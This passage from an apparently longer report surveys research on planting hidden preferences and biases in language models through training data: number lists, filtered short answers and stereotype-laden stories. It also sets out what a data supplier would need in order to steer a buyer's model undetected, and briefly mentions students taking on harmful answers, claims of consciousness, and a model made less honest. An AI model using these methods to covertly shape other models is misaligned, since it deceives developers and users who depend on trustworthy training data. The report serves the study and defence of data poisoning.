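The lower estimate of the chance of exposure seems more accurate. Journalists could examine the Israeli sites because they were public and the contracts were on file, whereas commercial training sets are private and their buyers are often secret. A developer who noticed a political lean in purchased data might think it was accidental, or quietly drop the supplier to avoid alarming customers. American power companies influenced schoolbooks for years before investigators obtained their letters.

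The lack of reported cases is not evidence of a hidden campaign, because there would also be none if nobody had tried. Publishing web pages is legal in most places and needs no accomplice inside a data company. A supplier caught altering data could lose the few developers who provide most of its income, so many of those who want to influence models may have published on the open web instead.

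## Number lists that passed on a model's preferences

The state-media experiments changed a model's political answers with text about politics, but in subliminal learning the training text can be unrelated to the trait it passes on. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues first reported the effect in July 2025. A model they trained only on lists of numbers came to favour owls because the model that wrote the numbers favoured them. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

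### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, to tell OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls. They gave this model, the teacher, short lists of numbers to continue and threw out every reply that contained anything but numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining replies. The student never received the system prompt, and nothing in its training data mentioned owls.

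After training on the teacher's numbers, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, did so 12 percent of the time. The control is needed because fine-tuning on any teacher's numbers might change a model's answers about animals.

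The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. In another version of the experiment, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. Its student also gave harmful answers, even though the team had removed numbers with negative associations.

Cloud and colleagues could not find the preference by examining the data. Hadley and Gultepe recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that other models used as judges failed to identify it, and so did the student's own model when the researchers gave it the examples as input instead of training it on them. Shuffling the numbers within each reply largely destroyed the effect.

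With Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, the team found the effect only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Cloud and colleagues also acknowledge that favourite animals are very simple traits, and later experiments have tried other kinds. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests, while a control student stayed at the original model's 26.6 percent accuracy. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) connected a student trained on number lists to an image generator, which then drew the student's favourite animal more often.

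### A guarantee for models with the same start

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result for a student and teacher that start from the same weights. If the teacher has since changed only slightly, one small training step towards its outputs cannot move the student in the opposite direction from the teacher's change, whatever inputs the student trains on.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument in symbols. Let *t* be the change in the teacher's weights, and let *J* be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes a little. The teacher's outputs have then shifted by about *Jt*. A student that takes one step to copy that shift changes its own weights by

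*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jt*

where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the two changes point the same way, multiply them weight by weight and add up the results:

*t* · *s* = *η* |*Jt*|² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it cannot be negative.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, that both start at 0. Its liking for owls is 2*a* + *b*, and its score for writing a certain number is *a* − 3*b*.

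1. The teacher takes one step towards liking owls, which changes its weights to *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1. Its liking for owls rises to 0.5. Its number score falls to 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, as a side effect.
2. The student starts at 0 and trains only to copy the number score of −0.1. With *η* = 0.1, one step changes its weights to *a* = −0.01 and *b* = 0.03.
3. The student's liking for owls is now 2 × (−0.01) + 0.03 = 0.01.

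The student's first weight moved the wrong way, but the second weight's movement more than offset this. If the number score had been *a* − 2*b* instead, the teacher's step would have left the score at 0 and the student would have learned nothing. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the student does not move against the teacher's change.

The guarantee does not hold for a student that starts with different weights. Suppose it starts at *a* = −0.4 and *b* = 0, with a number score of −0.4. To copy the teacher, it must raise that score, and one step changes *a* by 0.03 and *b* by −0.09. Its liking for owls falls from −0.8 to −0.83, even though it now imitates the owl-loving teacher better.

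The theorem also assumes that both changes are small enough for *J* to stay nearly constant, and that the student copies the teacher's actual output scores. A list of numbers is only a sample drawn from those scores. For the student to acquire the trait itself, the teacher must have acquired it through a training step of its own. In the best-known experiment, the owl-loving GPT-4.1 had the same weights as its student and differed only in its system prompt, so the theorem does not directly cover that case. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with fine-tuned teachers.

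### From one step to thousands

Real training takes many steps, and the theorem covers only the first. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested the later steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to classify digits with the ten digit outputs. The student had the same starting weights as the teacher and learned only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

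The student could then read digits with 55 percent accuracy on average, although it had never trained on any. Guessing would give about 10 percent. At 78 percent of the steps, copying the spare outputs also pushed the student very slightly towards reading digits. The similarity between the two directions averaged 0.0075, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same. When Kitkana and Arora removed the push towards reading digits from each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, while the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that many slight pushes caused the transfer, at least in small networks.

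Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that random noise works better than real images in this experiment because it activates every part of the network, including the parts that read digits. A narrow set of images may not activate those parts.

Zhang and Chen found that a teacher passed on less of its ability if it had moved too far from the starting point, and that a student could miss a trait if the outputs it copied revealed little about that trait. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals and had the student copy only its answers about digits. A small network picked up about 41 percent of the teacher's error rate, but networks designed for images picked up almost none.

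### Log-linearity

The theorem does not explain what it is about a list of numbers that favours owls, and researchers proposed several answers in 2026. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from a regularity in the probabilities that models give to whole responses. For a system prompt *s*, a user's prompt *p* and a response *r*, their hypothesis is

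log Pr(*r* | *s*, *p*) ≈ *φ*(*s*) · *ψ*(*p*, *r*)

Here *φ*(*s*) and *ψ*(*p*, *r*) are lists of perhaps 10,000 numbers each. The first describes the system prompt, and the second describes the user's prompt together with the response. If this is right, adding a system prompt about owls shifts the model in one fixed direction, *φ*(owls) − *φ*(no system prompt).

Number lists written by a teacher model prompted to love owls are, on average, slightly more probable with that prompt than without it. Fine-tuning a student model on thousands of these lists adds up their small effects, and the student ends up behaving as if it had the prompt.

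Aden-Ali and colleagues used this idea to select data instead of generating it. They took an ordinary preference dataset, in which each prompt comes with a preferred response *r*⁺ and a rejected one *r*⁻, and scored every pair:

*w* = [log Pr(*r*⁺ | *s*, *p*) − log Pr(*r*⁻ | *s*, *p*)] − [log Pr(*r*⁺ | *p*) − log Pr(*r*⁻ | *p*)]

Suppose a model normally assigns the preferred response twice the probability of the rejected one, and 2.2 times the probability with the owl prompt. The score is log 2.2 − log 2, or about 0.1. Nobody would notice such a small difference by reading the pair. The team kept only the highest-scoring pairs and trained students on them without any system prompt. In one test, the system prompt used for scoring told the model to answer in Spanish. The student answered in Spanish even though the selected data contained only English.

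A second group confirmed in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) that training on pairs selected this way strengthens the intended trait more than training on a random selection does. For a buyer of training data, this is a more awkward result than the owls. Every example is genuine, and a record of who wrote each one would look spotless, because the steering lies entirely in which examples the supplier left out. (The same scores might also help buyers to screen data.)

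The explanation also assumes that fine-tuning leaves *ψ* mostly unchanged and that *ψ* is roughly the same in different models. Syla and Li state both assumptions in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), their notes on a lecture by one of the researchers. If the second is right, a dataset selected with one model should be able to steer another, and the experiments with preference data support this. But if *ψ* were fully shared, number lists should also pass preferences easily between different models, and they don't.

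### A steering vector

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model processes text. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to the activations can change the model's behaviour, for instance by making it talk about cats. The researchers propose that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector by imitating the number lists the teacher wrote.

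They tested this in both the teacher and the student. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers left the student with almost none of the preference. Cancelling the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the preference. As they acknowledge, the vector therefore explains much of the effect but not all of it.

The account also predicts which traits will pass to students. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that students mostly learned to favour the same ones that a vector could make a model favour. In Qwen, vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students did not learn those preferences either. On this account, a supplier hoping to pass on sympathy for a government would need a model in which a single vector could produce it.

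Students even learned random vectors that represented nothing, which helps explain how meaningless data can carry a preference. A vector for cats makes a model talk about cats, but it also changes which numbers the model chooses, in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but not the changes to the numbers, and a copy of the same model can recover the vector from those changes.

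### Accidental connections

Hadley and Gultepe put more emphasis on chance, arguing that most links between a model's preferences and the numbers it writes are accidental by-products of how that model's weights turned out. A meaningful link would be a cat-loving model writing more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. The teacher and student share the accidental links, so the student can pick up the preference from the numbers.

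To test this, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links and add accidental ones. The student's shift in preference grew 1.9 times larger in Google's Gemma 2B and 1.3 times larger in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. This supports their view, but the noise might also have made the models easier to influence in general. Giving the teacher and student different noise would help separate these possibilities, but they report that they did not run that test.

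Other results from Hadley and Gultepe conflict with Blank and colleagues' account. When Hadley and Gultepe gave the teacher its preference with a steering vector, the student learned that vector, but when they used a system prompt, as in the original experiment, they found no such vector in the student. The disagreement may come partly from the teams looking for different vectors, since Blank and colleagues calculated theirs from the system prompt and Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from requests to describe each animal. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers, with no target to match, and it failed to pass on the preference reliably. The two teams mostly used different models, so each account may hold only for some models.

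| Account | What carries the preference | Expected result between different models |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linearity | Many examples that each lean slightly in a prompt's direction | Transfer should often work |
| Steering vector | Disturbances from which a student can recover one vector | Number lists should mostly fail |
| Accidental connections | Links between traits and numbers peculiar to one model | Number lists should fail unless the models share those links |

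In all the accounts, the student becomes more like the teacher because imitating the teacher's outputs requires it, not because it decodes a hidden message. In all of them, too, the signal is spread over so many examples that reading them one by one reveals little. The log-linearity and steering-vector accounts both treat a system prompt as a shift in a single direction. The accounts differ mainly on how far models share the same directions. The answer may depend on the data, because ordinary sentences can carry associations that many models share, while filtered numbers mostly carry the peculiarities of one model.

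### How the student is trained

Whether a student picks up the preference also depends heavily on the training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits the number of directions in which it can change the model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

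Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected this by adjusting the size of the training steps separately for each rank. The effect was then strongest at the lowest rank and declined steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, against 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained. Full training did pass on the preference with far more data, so calling the effect an artifact overstates the case.

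Feng and colleagues found that limiting how far fine-tuning can change a model made it more susceptible to the teacher's preference instead of protecting it. This held for several kinds of limit, including penalties for moving away from the original weights. They suggest that such limits favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to predict its numbers. The theorem may offer another reason, since its guarantee is most reliable near the shared starting point.

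The preference can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen, using its standard system prompt, on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. With the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers about favourite animals. Without a system prompt, it did so in 12.9 percent, close to the original model's 8.9 percent. The standard prompt had become an accidental trigger, so an auditor who left it out would have missed most of the preference. An auditor who asks about the preference directly can miss it too. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a story.

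### Different models

Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Blank and colleagues offer a reason, having found that steering one model with its own vector made it better at predicting numbers from a similarly steered copy of itself. Steering OLMo with its own vectors, however, made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

The limit has exceptions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students from Pythia and OLMo, two families of open research models. They varied whether teacher and student shared starting weights, pretraining data, size or design. They then counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

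| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same start, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different start, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different start and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

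The points measure the probability that the student assigns to the animal's name as the next word. Transfer between different models happened too often to be chance, but it was usually slight. The medians leave out the students that did not beat the controls. Transfer was much stronger in a few pairs, and the largest rise between Pythia and OLMo was 18.9 points.

These results are consistent with the theorem, which shows that a student that shares its teacher's starting weights cannot move in the wrong direction. The theorem does not show that transfer requires shared starting weights. But the results weaken the idea that only the starting weights matter. Among the OLMo models, students that shared only their teacher's pretraining data rose by a median of 3.4 points, compared with 2.1 points for students that shared only their teacher's starting weights.

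Tang and colleagues also found that some of the signal lies in how often each number appears. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched those frequencies. Between copies of the same model, these lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. The models were all small and had no training as chatbots, so the figures may not apply to commercial systems.

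### What an outside supplier would need to know

A supplier who wanted to steer a model with number lists, or with other data with no visible connection to the trait, would first need to know which model the buyer planned to train. Suppliers to the big developers often wouldn't know this, because the next model may not exist yet and its starting weights are secret. A supplier could generate data with the developer's current public model, but this would probably work well only if the new model was built from the same base. Some evidence suggests that closely related models are similar enough. Blank and colleagues found that vectors from two versions of OLMo helped to predict each other's numbers, though this is not the same as training one version on the other's data.

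The supplier would also have to guess the training method and the system prompt, and getting either wrong could leave little or no effect. Most demonstrations have used tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), so the supplier would need a buyer who wants that much suitable data. Few buyers want lists of random numbers, though many want code.

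Fine-tuning services remove much of this uncertainty. The customer chooses the model, often from a short public list, and may well tell the data supplier which one. If the model is open, the supplier can download the same weights and test the data before selling it. OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains customers' copies, but the original experiment succeeded using that service.

The conditions are easiest to meet inside a developer, where one model (the teacher) often writes training data for another (the student) built from the same base. Someone who could change the teacher's system prompt could affect the student without directly touching the data. Preferences could also pass between models by accident if contractors secretly use a developer's chatbot to write answers they sell back to that developer, since the chatbot and the model trained on its answers may be closely related.

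If a supplier can't find out which model will be trained on its data, ordinary sentences work better than numbers, because they can pass preferences from one family of models to another.

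## Ordinary-looking answers that passed a preference to other models

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to a supplier selling question-and-answer pairs without knowing which model will be trained on them. They gave a model a hidden preference for a country, a person or a religion and had it answer everyday questions. They then removed the answers that revealed the preference and trained several other models on the rest. Most of those models named the same country, person or religion as their favourite.

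### Fifty-two thousand short answers

The questions came from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions that researchers use to turn text predictors into assistants. Typical requests are to explain a technical term, correct a sentence or list things to take camping. Two teacher models, Google's Gemma-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered in as few words as possible. In a system prompt, the team instructed them to favour one of four arbitrarily chosen targets: Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom.

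The data had a legitimate use because its answers were short, and a buyer might well want a model that replies briefly. Training on it cut GPT-4.1's average reply to a standard set of questions from 273 characters to 33. Training on clean data, which the same teachers wrote without the instruction about the target, shortened replies by almost exactly the same amount.

Before training, the team discarded every answer that a keyword list or an AI judge linked to the target. The remaining answers read like those of a terse assistant. In the British set, one answer describes an API, which lets programs exchange data, as "a software intermediary", and another correctly converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit.

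The team trained four students on each set: GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2. They asked each student for its favourite religion, leader, president or country, using about 50 versions of the same question. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the exact target. The first figure in each cell is for students trained on Gemma-3's answers, and the second for those trained on GPT-4.1's.

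| Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3 | OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 80 / 96 | 66 / 20 | 62 / 10 | 42 / 40 |
| Reagan | 84 / 92 | 76 / 42 | 92 / 34 | 74 / 68 |
| Stalin | 16 / 2 | 65 / 0 | 18 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| United Kingdom | 44 / 90 | 46 / 62 | 34 / 10 | 10 / 28 |

After clean training, no student named a target in more than 2 percent of its answers. Draganov and colleagues report an average of 51 percent after altered training, but that figure matches only the 16 runs on Gemma-3's answers. The average across all 32 runs is 44 percent.

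GPT-4.1's answers passed on the preference much more effectively to GPT-4.1 itself (70 percent on average) than to the other three students (26 percent). Gemma-3's answers affected both OpenAI models slightly more than they affected Gemma-3. A shared starting model can help, but ordinary text can pass on a preference without one. Number lists depend far more on a shared starting model. When Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million number lists from a Qwen model that preferred cats, the Llama model named cats in only a few percent of its answers, while a Qwen student did so in 57 to 80 percent.

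Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, and some are unreliable. The team repeated the Gemma-3 runs after deleting a random tenth of the data, which should have made almost no difference. OLMo-2 then named Stalin in 35 percent of its answers, up from 2 percent, and the United Kingdom in 32 percent, up from 10 percent. The contrast with clean training is much too large to be due to chance, but small differences between cells mean little.

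GPT-4.1 failed to write effective pro-Stalin data for any student. Draganov and colleagues suggest that a well-behaved model may refuse to play a Stalin admirer even when instructed to. Such a refusal would protect a buyer only if the supplier had no other teacher to use, and Gemma-3 played the role more readily. The effect also persisted when GPT-4.1 Mini was trained on an equal mixture of both teachers' answers. It then named Catholicism and the United Kingdom 44 percent of the time each, and Reagan 22 percent of the time.

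### What a favourite shows

Naming a favourite leader is weak evidence of a model's values, because training may only have made the word "Stalin" more likely to appear in any answer about leaders. The team therefore also asked for least favourites. GPT-4.1 named Stalin as its least favourite leader in 36 percent of answers after clean training on Gemma-3's text, and in none after training on the pro-Stalin version. That figure should have risen if the name had only become more frequent, so the training changed the attitude that the answers expressed. However, the percentages suggest this check used only about 11 questions.

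The preference often transferred imprecisely. OLMo-2 named Catholicism in 42 percent of its answers, but some form of Christianity in 92 percent. GPT-4.1 named Stalin in 16 percent, and Stalin, Lenin, Khrushchev or Putin in 47 percent. A supplier trying to promote one bank this way might also promote its competitors.

The team did not test whether the preference affected anything else the students did. A model that really favoured Reagan would presumably describe a dispute over tax cuts differently, or choose different presidents as examples of good leadership. The team also trained a Llama model on data from teachers that claimed to be conscious or superintelligent. The student claimed to be conscious in 56 percent of answers, compared with 16 percent after clean training. It claimed to be smarter than people or other models 100 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent after clean training.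 This experiment tested more than favourites, but it still measured only what the model said about itself.

More complex behaviour may be harder to pass on. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to behaviours such as resisting shutdown. They found that this and other methods from research on subliminal learning worked better on preferences than on open-ended behaviours.

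The altered data also lowered test scores, which a buyer could notice. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56 percent after training on Gemma-3's clean answers but averaged 29 percent after training on its altered ones. For GPT-4.1, the scores were 70 and 57 percent. The loss was smaller when GPT-4.1 was the teacher, at about 10 points for GPT-4.1 Mini. A developer who compared models trained with and without the altered data might reject it as poor quality without learning that it was slanted.

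### Stereotypes in stories and code

A second experiment tested answers about people rather than favourites. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) weakened a teacher model's safety training and then told the model to treat a stereotype as fact, for instance that Muslims are dangerous or that poor people are lazy. The teacher produced creative writing, code and solutions to maths problems. The team removed anything that referred to the stereotyped group, even indirectly, and trained student models on the rest.

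They measured the result with BBQ, a test made up of questions such as who probably planted a bomb, in situations where the text does not say. The right answer is always "unknown". The score is

*score* = *b* × (1 − *a*) × 100

where *a* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly and *b* is its tendency to choose the stereotyped group. With invented figures, a model that is right 60 percent of the time and has a tendency of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20.

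Training on creative writing raised the score by an average of 25.2 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 19.5 in Mistral 7B and 16.4 in OLMo-2 7B. Code raised it by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points, and maths by no more than 2.5 in any test. These figures make the method look slightly more effective than it is, because Cho and colleagues report the highest score that each student reached at any stage of training. Llama's rise from code averaged 13.2 points after three passes through the data but only 4.5 after six, while its rise from creative writing stayed at about 22.

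A weakness of the score is that it also rises when a model becomes more willing to guess. If the model in the example were right only 40 percent of the time, it would score 30 even though its tendency hadn't changed. But more willingness to guess should raise the scores for other groups about as much, and in all eight cases that Cho and colleagues list, the target's score rose more. Llama's score for Muslims rose 31.7 points after training on the anti-Muslim teacher's stories, while its average for other religions fell by 3 points. The difference was less clear for gender, where Llama's score rose 16 points for men, the target, and 8.4 for the other groups.

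The bias also appeared in free-form answers. An AI judge rated 18.8 percent of the original Llama's answers about social class as biased, and about 80 percent after training on stories from the teacher with the bias that poor people are lazy. Another student answered a question about typical careers with the claim that African Americans tend to do well in sports and music and Asian Americans in academics. This is much better evidence of changed values than a change in favourite country, because it affects the model's answers to users about real people.

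Cho and colleagues report that the students' scores on tests of general ability in science, arithmetic and programming changed by at most 0.12 percentage points. Changes that small would be surprising after any fine-tuning. If the published figures are fractions rather than percentage points, the largest loss would be 12 points, which many buyers would notice.

The method worked much less well when the teacher model that wrote the data came from a different family than the model trained on it. Across the four stereotypes, Mistral's score rose by an average of 19.3 points with a Mistral teacher and 6.6 with a Llama teacher. OLMo-2's rose by 13.5 points with an OLMo-2 teacher and fell by 2.7 with a Llama teacher. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a supplier who doesn't know the buyer's model.

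### Which data and targets work best

Both experiments worked best with tasks that have many acceptable answers. Draganov and colleagues sorted the Alpaca questions by how much freedom each one allows, then trained Gemma-3 on pro-Catholic answers to different groups of 5,000. The student named Catholicism more than half the time when trained on the most open-ended group, but less than 20 percent of the time when trained on the middle or most restrictive group. Cho and colleagues' ranking of stories, code and maths fits this pattern, since writing a story involves far more free choices than adding two numbers.

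The share of altered data mattered more than the amount. In the same experiment, 2,000 altered answers mixed with 3,000 clean ones had about as much effect as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. The team's blog post, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), reports that a mixture of half open-ended altered answers and half clean answers had no effect. Replacing the clean half with altered answers to restrictive questions made the mixture work.

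Draganov and colleagues conclude that even the restrictive answers carry some of the preference. Another explanation, raised in the discussion below the post, is that clean answers pull the student back towards its normal behaviour, while the restrictive ones have no effect. Either way, a supplier who provides a small part of a developer's fine-tuning data might achieve little by this method, though the experiment covered only one target and one student.

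The choice of target made an even bigger difference. The team tried 30 public figures as targets, using GPT-4.1 Mini as the teacher and three sizes of Gemma-3 as students. Marie Curie, Nelson Mandela and Albert Einstein gained between 18 and 58 percentage points in every student, while Angela Merkel, George Orwell and Pablo Picasso gained nothing in any of them. Even in the largest student, half of the 30 figures gained 4 points or less.

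Training tended to increase a student's preference more for figures it already favored, though not reliably. Before training, the students preferred the physicist Richard Feynman to most of the others, but altered data barely changed their preference for him. Cho and colleagues found a clearer version of the same pattern when they reversed the stereotypes, so that the teacher associated poor people with diligence or Muslims with safety. The share of answers leaning the intended way rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points, compared with 26 to 62 for the ordinary stereotypes.

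It seems much easier to strengthen a leaning that a model already has than to create a new one. A supplier would therefore probably find it harder to promote an obscure product than to exploit a common prejudice. However, the test recorded only each model's favourite person, so it would have shown no change if training had raised Merkel from fiftieth to second place.

Larger students were somewhat more susceptible. Six of the 30 figures gained at least 10 points in the two smaller versions of Gemma-3 (4 billion and 12 billion weights), and 11 did in the 27-billion version. Three sizes of one model are too few to predict what would happen in the far larger models that most people use.

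### What carries the preference

Draganov and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they probably associate similar phrasing with, for example, Britain. A teacher model instructed to love Britain will choose slightly more British phrasing, and a student that imitates thousands of its answers moves towards whatever it associates with that phrasing. This would explain why the effect crosses between model families and why open-ended questions strengthen it. It also fits the finding that the preference survived, somewhat weakened, when another model reworded every answer.

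The blog post mentions some visible traces of the preference, with the pro-Stalin answers repeatedly mentioning "forging ahead" and crushing dissent. But student models still acquired the preference after an AI judge had removed the answers it could connect with the target, and the team admits that it cannot identify what carries the preference even when it knows what to look for.

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for traces of the preference in whole datasets instead of single answers. They represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, averaged these lists over the dataset, subtracted the average for clean answers, and searched for the words closest to the difference. For GPT-4.1's pro-Catholic answers, the closest words included "compassion", "dignity" and "spirituality". This supports the idea that small differences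 in wording across many answers carry the preference.

In the same analysis, each teacher expressed its preference in different vocabulary, which complicates the idea of shared associations. For Britain, the closest words were "telly" and "bloke" with GPT-4.1, "antiques" and "vintage" with Gemma-3, and "enjoy" and "celebrate" with Qwen. Any model will connect "bloke" with Britain, but it is less clear why one would connect "celebrate" with it. Jürß and Liò also measured only the topic, so a dataset hostile to Britain might look much the same in their analysis.

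Openly favourable text does not explain the effect either. Draganov and colleagues used a steering vector to make a teacher favour each target, and left the teacher's most obvious praise in the data. In most cases, students trained on that data named the target or something similar less than 20 percent of the time, well below the usual result with the filtered answers. The team finds this confusing. It is also a reason to doubt that ordinary answers pass on a preference through a single steering vector, as Blank and colleagues think number lists do.

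Shah, Chooi and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, compared the two kinds of data directly by having Qwen 2.5 7B write Alpaca answers and, separately, number lists under a hidden instruction to be fond of one of 19 animals. They gave every example two scores. The first measured how much more probable the hidden instruction made each word, on average. The second measured how far the example moved the model's activations in the direction that represents liking the animal. This second score should pick up meanings that a person could recognise.

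They then trained students on the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, the 10,000 with the lowest, and a random 10,000. Both scores predicted how strongly the student would come to prefer the animal when the examples were ordinary answers, but only the first score did when they were number lists. Picking the highest-scoring answers also strengthened the transfer from Qwen 2.5 7B to the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B, but picking the highest-scoring number lists did not.

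Shah and colleagues conclude that number lists are harder for people to detect but seldom work on a different model. Ordinary text works on more models but leaves traces that a careful reader could in principle find. They treat the two as separate phenomena and use the term "subliminal learning" only for the effect of number lists. The evidence on transfer between models is weaker than the rest. They note that number lists may be unable to pass preferences between those two Qwen models, in which case no selection could have helped.

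Shah and colleagues also found that a teacher can pass on a habit without writing any of the training text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each word. They instructed a Llama teacher to answer everything in Hindi, but blocked Hindi characters during training, so the student saw and wrote only English. After training on 50 well-chosen English questions, a smaller Llama student answered 83 percent of new English questions at least partly in Hindi, compared with 44 percent after training on 50 random questions. Inspecting the answers would be useless, since the buyer's own model wrote them.

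### From the laboratory to a commercial model

The main experiment is close to real conditions for customers of fine-tuning services. Draganov and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini through OpenAI's service, which accepted the altered data, and the whole study cost only several thousand dollars. A company that bought the same data to make its chatbot more concise could have given the chatbot the same preference.

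Nobody has tested these methods in the full training of a general commercial model. The main runs of *Phantom Transfer* altered every example, whereas a developer would mix one supplier's examples with many others. *Phantom Transfer* also trained its open student models with LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that number lists work much better with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but it is unclear whether the same is true of ordinary text.

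An accident at Anthropic suggests that the rest of a developer's training does not always cancel out the effect of a bad dataset. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on data meant to teach business skills, and found after release that this data had made the model less honest. The data looked ordinary and had no obvious connection with honesty. Nobody had meant to steer the model, so the case does not show that a supplier could produce a chosen disposition this way.

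The three experiments also didn't put the students through safety training after they had learned the preference or bias. Research on other planted behaviours suggests that later training would weaken the effect without reliably removing it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers planted a preference during pretraining and then taught the models to follow instructions. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports a more persistent behaviour, which still succeeded more than half the time after further training on 10,000 pairs of right and wrong mathematical reasoning. That training also made the model worse at its legitimate tasks. All these models were small, and commercial safety training is far more extensive than the training in these studies.

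None of the three teams formally tested whether human reviewers would notice anything wrong. Draganov and colleagues say only that the answers looked harmless to them. The nearest evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who showed machine-learning researchers 64 datasets made by several methods and had them predict a side effect of training on each. The researchers were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 86 percent for a leading AI model. The researchers also knew there was a side effect to find, which a reviewer checking a supplier's answers for mistakes would not know.

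## Harmless facts that changed a model's persona, and clean data that strengthened the effect

In subliminal learning and *Phantom Transfer*, the altered text came from a teacher model that already had the preference. Text can also change a model without such a teacher, through what it implies about who would write it. In December 2025, Jan Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1 answered as if it lived in the 19th century, even on topics other than birds, after they fine-tuned it only on outdated bird names.

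### Bird names from 1838

Each example asked for a bird species, and the answer was one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use, such as "Arctic Yager" and "Black-capped Titmouse". Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues later reused the list in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). They tested for the persona with questions that the bird data doesn't answer, such as how many states the US has and which diseases people should worry about.

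Fine-tuning makes the old names more probable. The model could be memorising them as facts about birds, or it could be starting to answer like the writers in its pretraining data who used them. The second explanation, called persona selection, would mean that its answers on every other subject change too. Ye and colleagues list two other explanations, ordinary learning from the data and the geometry of the model's internal representations, and say that researchers have had too few examples to test any of the three properly.

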